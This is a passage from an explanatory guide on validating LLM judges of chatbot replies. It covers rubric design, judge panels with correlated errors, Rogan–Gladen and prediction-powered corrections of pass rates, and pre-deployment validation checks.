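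Developers should measure the judge's accuracy on the replies that reach it. Suppose a judge agrees with human raters on all 60 replies that exactly match the reference answer and on 30 of the 40 that don't. Its agreement is 90% on the whole sample but only 75% on the replies it would score in the cascade.

### Facts for a program, qualities for a judge

In a reply to the customer with damaged shoes, a program can check that the postage charge is zero and that the order number and return address match the shop's records. A judge should assess whether the next step is clear and the tone is suitable.

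*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. Developers first list what the chatbot has to do, then use a judge only for qualities that a rubric can define and code for checks against known facts. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) similarly sorts the instructions of human-resources applications into objective and subjective ones before testing how stable judges are on each type.

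This split stops the judge from guessing at facts it doesn't have, but it misses errors in facts that nobody thought to check. The program can also accept a reply that contains the right address but tells the customer not to use it.

If a reply has to pass every check, false negatives accumulate. When five checks each pass 95% of good replies and their errors are independent, only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of good replies pass all five. Reporting each check separately shows which one causes the failures.

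### One narrow question at a time

The shop could turn each criterion in its rubric into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the reply offer a refund or a replacement?", rather than ask for one verdict on the reply about the damaged shoes. The judge answers each question in a separate call, and a program combines the answers. Asking everything at once can make a judge more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) describes a chatbot reply that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it checked the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document that includes this rule. Almost all such inconsistencies were in this direction, and they became more common with longer sets of rules in every model tested.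 Clearer rules and further training helped, but prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably do so.

Separate calls also keep a judge's impression of one quality from affecting its score for another. Google calls this influence a halo effect in its October 2026 guidance, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Combining the answers in code makes the overall verdict follow from the scores on the separate criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured how well judges' own overall verdicts follow from those scores, and found that many widely used judges don't apply their rubric faithfully.

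Like any rubric, a set of narrow questions misses faults that no question covers, and the judge can still get individual answers wrong. Asking each question in a separate call also costs more.

### What better prompting achieved

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing judges' biases. These included a rubric with five criteria, reasoning before the verdict, and a combination of the two that also judged each pair in both orders. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where one reply is clearly better.

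| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

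On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Llama's gain of 4.5 points was significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons. No strategy significantly raised agreement for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a test of this size can easily miss a gain of less than 4 or 5 points. The rubric alone changed agreement by at most about 2 points for any judge.

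Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash seem to have improved for different reasons. With the plain prompt, Claude called 98 ties and people called 97, but Claude had the lowest agreement, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. Reasoning reduced its ties to 14. Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 ties at first and 65 with the combined strategy, which turns any disagreement between the two orders into a tie. Some of its gain probably came from matching more of the human ties.

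LLMBar has no ties to match, and the combined strategy made three of the five judges worse on it. Reasoning in a single order did no harm on either test and raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points, so it is the safer choice for an untested judge.

Judges can remain biased even when their agreement with human raters improves. The combined strategy slightly increased Claude's preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.73, while reasoning alone reduced it to +0.49. No strategy consistently reduced the preference for longer replies. Soumik recommends putting both replies in the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Developers can correct for length with a measure such as the length-controlled win rate.

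Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy cost about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude with the same strategy cost about $0.015. Their agreement differed by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. This evidence shows similar quality at a much lower price, but it does not establish Soumik's main practical claim that a cheaper model can beat the leading ones.

### Panels of different judges

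A majority vote among several models removes errors that the models make independently. But different models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

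For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also reports that established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when those methods could use the correct answers.

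Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its method gives less weight to the repeated votes of judges that agree more often than their individual accuracy would predict. It identifies these judges from the votes alone, without human labels. The table shows its accuracy with ten judges.

| Task | Simple majority | Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | Correlations included |
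|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Quality of summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The last column gives the best of several versions for each task, so the gains look somewhat larger than a developer could expect from a version chosen in advance. The tasks also differ from those in the nine-judge study. Changing the weights doesn't help where every judge makes the same mistake.

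Voting can make things worse if the judges are lenient. In a National University of Singapore experiment described in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 LLMs assessed feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. They recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but less than 25% of incorrect feedback. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, majority voting helped only marginally, so the researchers proposed a "minority veto", which lets fewer than half of the judges reject a reply.

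A veto can work better, for example, when five judges each catch 25% of bad replies and wrongly fail 4% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to fail a reply | Bad replies caught | Good replies failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 76% | 18% |
| 2 of 5 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 10% | 0.1% |

The majority vote catches fewer bad replies than a single judge. Real judges share errors, so a veto would catch fewer bad replies than the table suggests, and developers need human labels to choose the number of votes.

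### Correcting a pass rate

If developers know how often a scorer makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true pass rate without finding the individual mistakes. Let θ be the true pass rate, p the rate that the scorer reports, s its sensitivity (another name for recall) and c its specificity. The earlier formula for a scorer's pass rate then becomes

p = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

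p = (s + c − 1) × θ + (1 − c)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

In the table of 100 replies, sensitivity (s) is 0.95 and specificity (c) is 0.30, so the denominator is 0.25. A reported pass rate of 90% corrects to (0.90 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.25 = 80%, and one of 85% corrects to 60%. The reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), which is 93% for this scorer, so it overstates the pass rate of almost every chatbot.

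*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. A judge decided whether the two comments in each pair were similar. On a labelled sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The sample had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs.

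The correction fails for a scorer that passes everything, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, which makes the denominator 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge close to this extreme, which caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure in agents that handled transactions. If such a judge reports no failures, developers can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate without human labels.

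### How a weak judge multiplies sampling error

The denominator s + c − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. The correction also divides the sampling error by J, so a J of 0.25 makes that error four times as large.

Suppose the scorer grades n replies, and people label another sample with m₁ good replies and m₀ bad ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

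SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J

The table applies this formula to 2,000 scored replies and the sample of 80 good and 20 bad replies. The last row is for a scorer that catches 18 of the 20 bad replies instead of 6.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate | Corrected rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 90% | 80% | ±23 points |
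| 0.95 | 0.30 | 85% | 60% | ±35 points |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 61% | 60% | ±7 points |

With the weak scorer, the corrected rates of 80% and 60% are therefore little more than guesses. If all the replies come from one chatbot, the shop would do better to ignore the scorer and report the human labels. People passed 80 of the 100 replies, a pass rate of 80% with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Scoring more replies barely reduces the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from having labels for only 20 bad replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad replies first, then choosing how many more of each to label to narrow the interval most. In one of their examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 needs about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. Developers who look for extra bad replies only among those the scorer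 marked as bad will overestimate its specificity.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that 48 labelled replies per system were too few for a precise corrected rate. Changing seven of the 600 labels could also erase one of the measured differences between systems. More labels would narrow the interval around the corrected rate, but developers would still have to assume that the labelled replies resemble the unlabelled ones.

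### When error rates differ between systems

The correction is more dangerous when developers measure a scorer's errors on one chatbot and apply them to another. In the earlier example, one chatbot is right 70% of the time but words its wrong replies smoothly. Its reported rate of 93.5% corrects to (0.935 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.25 = 94%, while the rate for the chatbot that is right 80% of the time corrects to 80%. The correction therefore widens the worse chatbot's false lead from 3.5 points to 14.

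Using the smoother chatbot's own specificity of 0.10 gives the right answer, 70%. But J is then only 0.05, which multiplies the sampling error by 20.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
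|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In maths, Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts also put the wrong model ahead, by 4.6 points, when it was actually 0.3 points behind.

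Fiedler also simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each system and comparing the estimates before sharing a correction. This requires labels for every system, so sharing then saves much less labeling.

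### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to adjust them. A refined version, PPI++, calculates

estimate = H + λ × (P_all − P_labelled)

H is the human raters' pass rate on the labelled replies, P_labelled is the scorer's pass rate on those same replies, and P_all is its pass rate on a much larger set. The number λ sets the weight given to the scorer's pass rates. The original method uses λ = 1, while PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

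Suppose people passed 80% of 100 labelled replies and the scorer passed 90% of them. The scorer passes only 85% of a very large set from the same chatbot, so the labelled replies may have been slightly better than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 80% minus 5 points, or 75%. The best λ is the covariance between the human and scorer verdicts divided by the variance of the scorer's verdicts. Here that is 0.04 / 0.09, or 0.44, which gives an estimate of 77.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 60% for the same data, because it relies on the scorer's 85% and a J of only 0.25.

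The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the scorer's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited scored replies, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ². The scorer of the 100 replies has a ρ of 0.33, so ρ² is 0.11 and it saves only 11% of the labelling. A judge that passed 98% of the good replies and caught 95% of the bad ones would save about 85%.

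*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and the judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Even if all the judge's errors are rejections of good replies, ρ² is only 0.44. The limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as a judge. It matters less for the shop, because a judge with the reference answer can easily be more accurate than the chatbot.

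PPI++ needs labels from the same chatbot and the same kinds of questions as the larger set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that PPI++ can be biased if the mix of replies changes, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. In Fiedler's simulations, where each model had its own labels, PPI++ was more reliable than Rogan–Gladen, especially with weak judges.

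### Validating a judge before using it

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before developers rely on a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside percent agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge pairs in both orders and report the win-rate bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that the software can't return a stored verdict.
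4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that the win-rate bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The second and fifth checks should also include the flip rate, since opposite preferences can cancel out in the win-rate bias.

Lagonsin reports that Google's October 2026 guidance has three parts. Developers measure how much a judge's scores vary when it scores the same reply again, and large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. They compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using measures that correct for chance. They use several judges, with a separate judge for each criterion and at least two different models for the same reply. Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. Judges often share errors, so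 this comparison can miss a problem that affects both models.

In addition to these two procedures, the shop needs labels for its own chatbots' replies, with the judge's false positives and false negatives counted separately for each chatbot. Public benchmarks don't contain its customers' questions, and a single agreement figure doesn't show which errors the judge makes.

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 examples rated by people, which is enough to find an unclear rubric but too few to measure specificity. If 20% of 50 replies are bad, the judge has only ten to catch, and a judge that misses a quarter of bad replies would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

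DeShong and colleagues add a check before labelling starts for missing scores, scores outside the scale and scores that never vary. In their trial, the check revealed that some of one chatbot's replies had been cut off, and that one judge reported invented facts that no other judge found. They propose that experts then grade the replies without seeing the judge's scores, so that those scores don't influence the labels used to test the judge. Developers can use the alternative annotator test to decide whether the judge can replace those experts.

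A judge that passes may not stay reliable. Norman and colleagues warn that providers can change a hosted model without announcing it, so the shop should keep a set of labelled replies and regularly rerun the judge on them. It also needs new labels when it changes its chatbot, because the new one may make mistakes that the judge is worse at catching.
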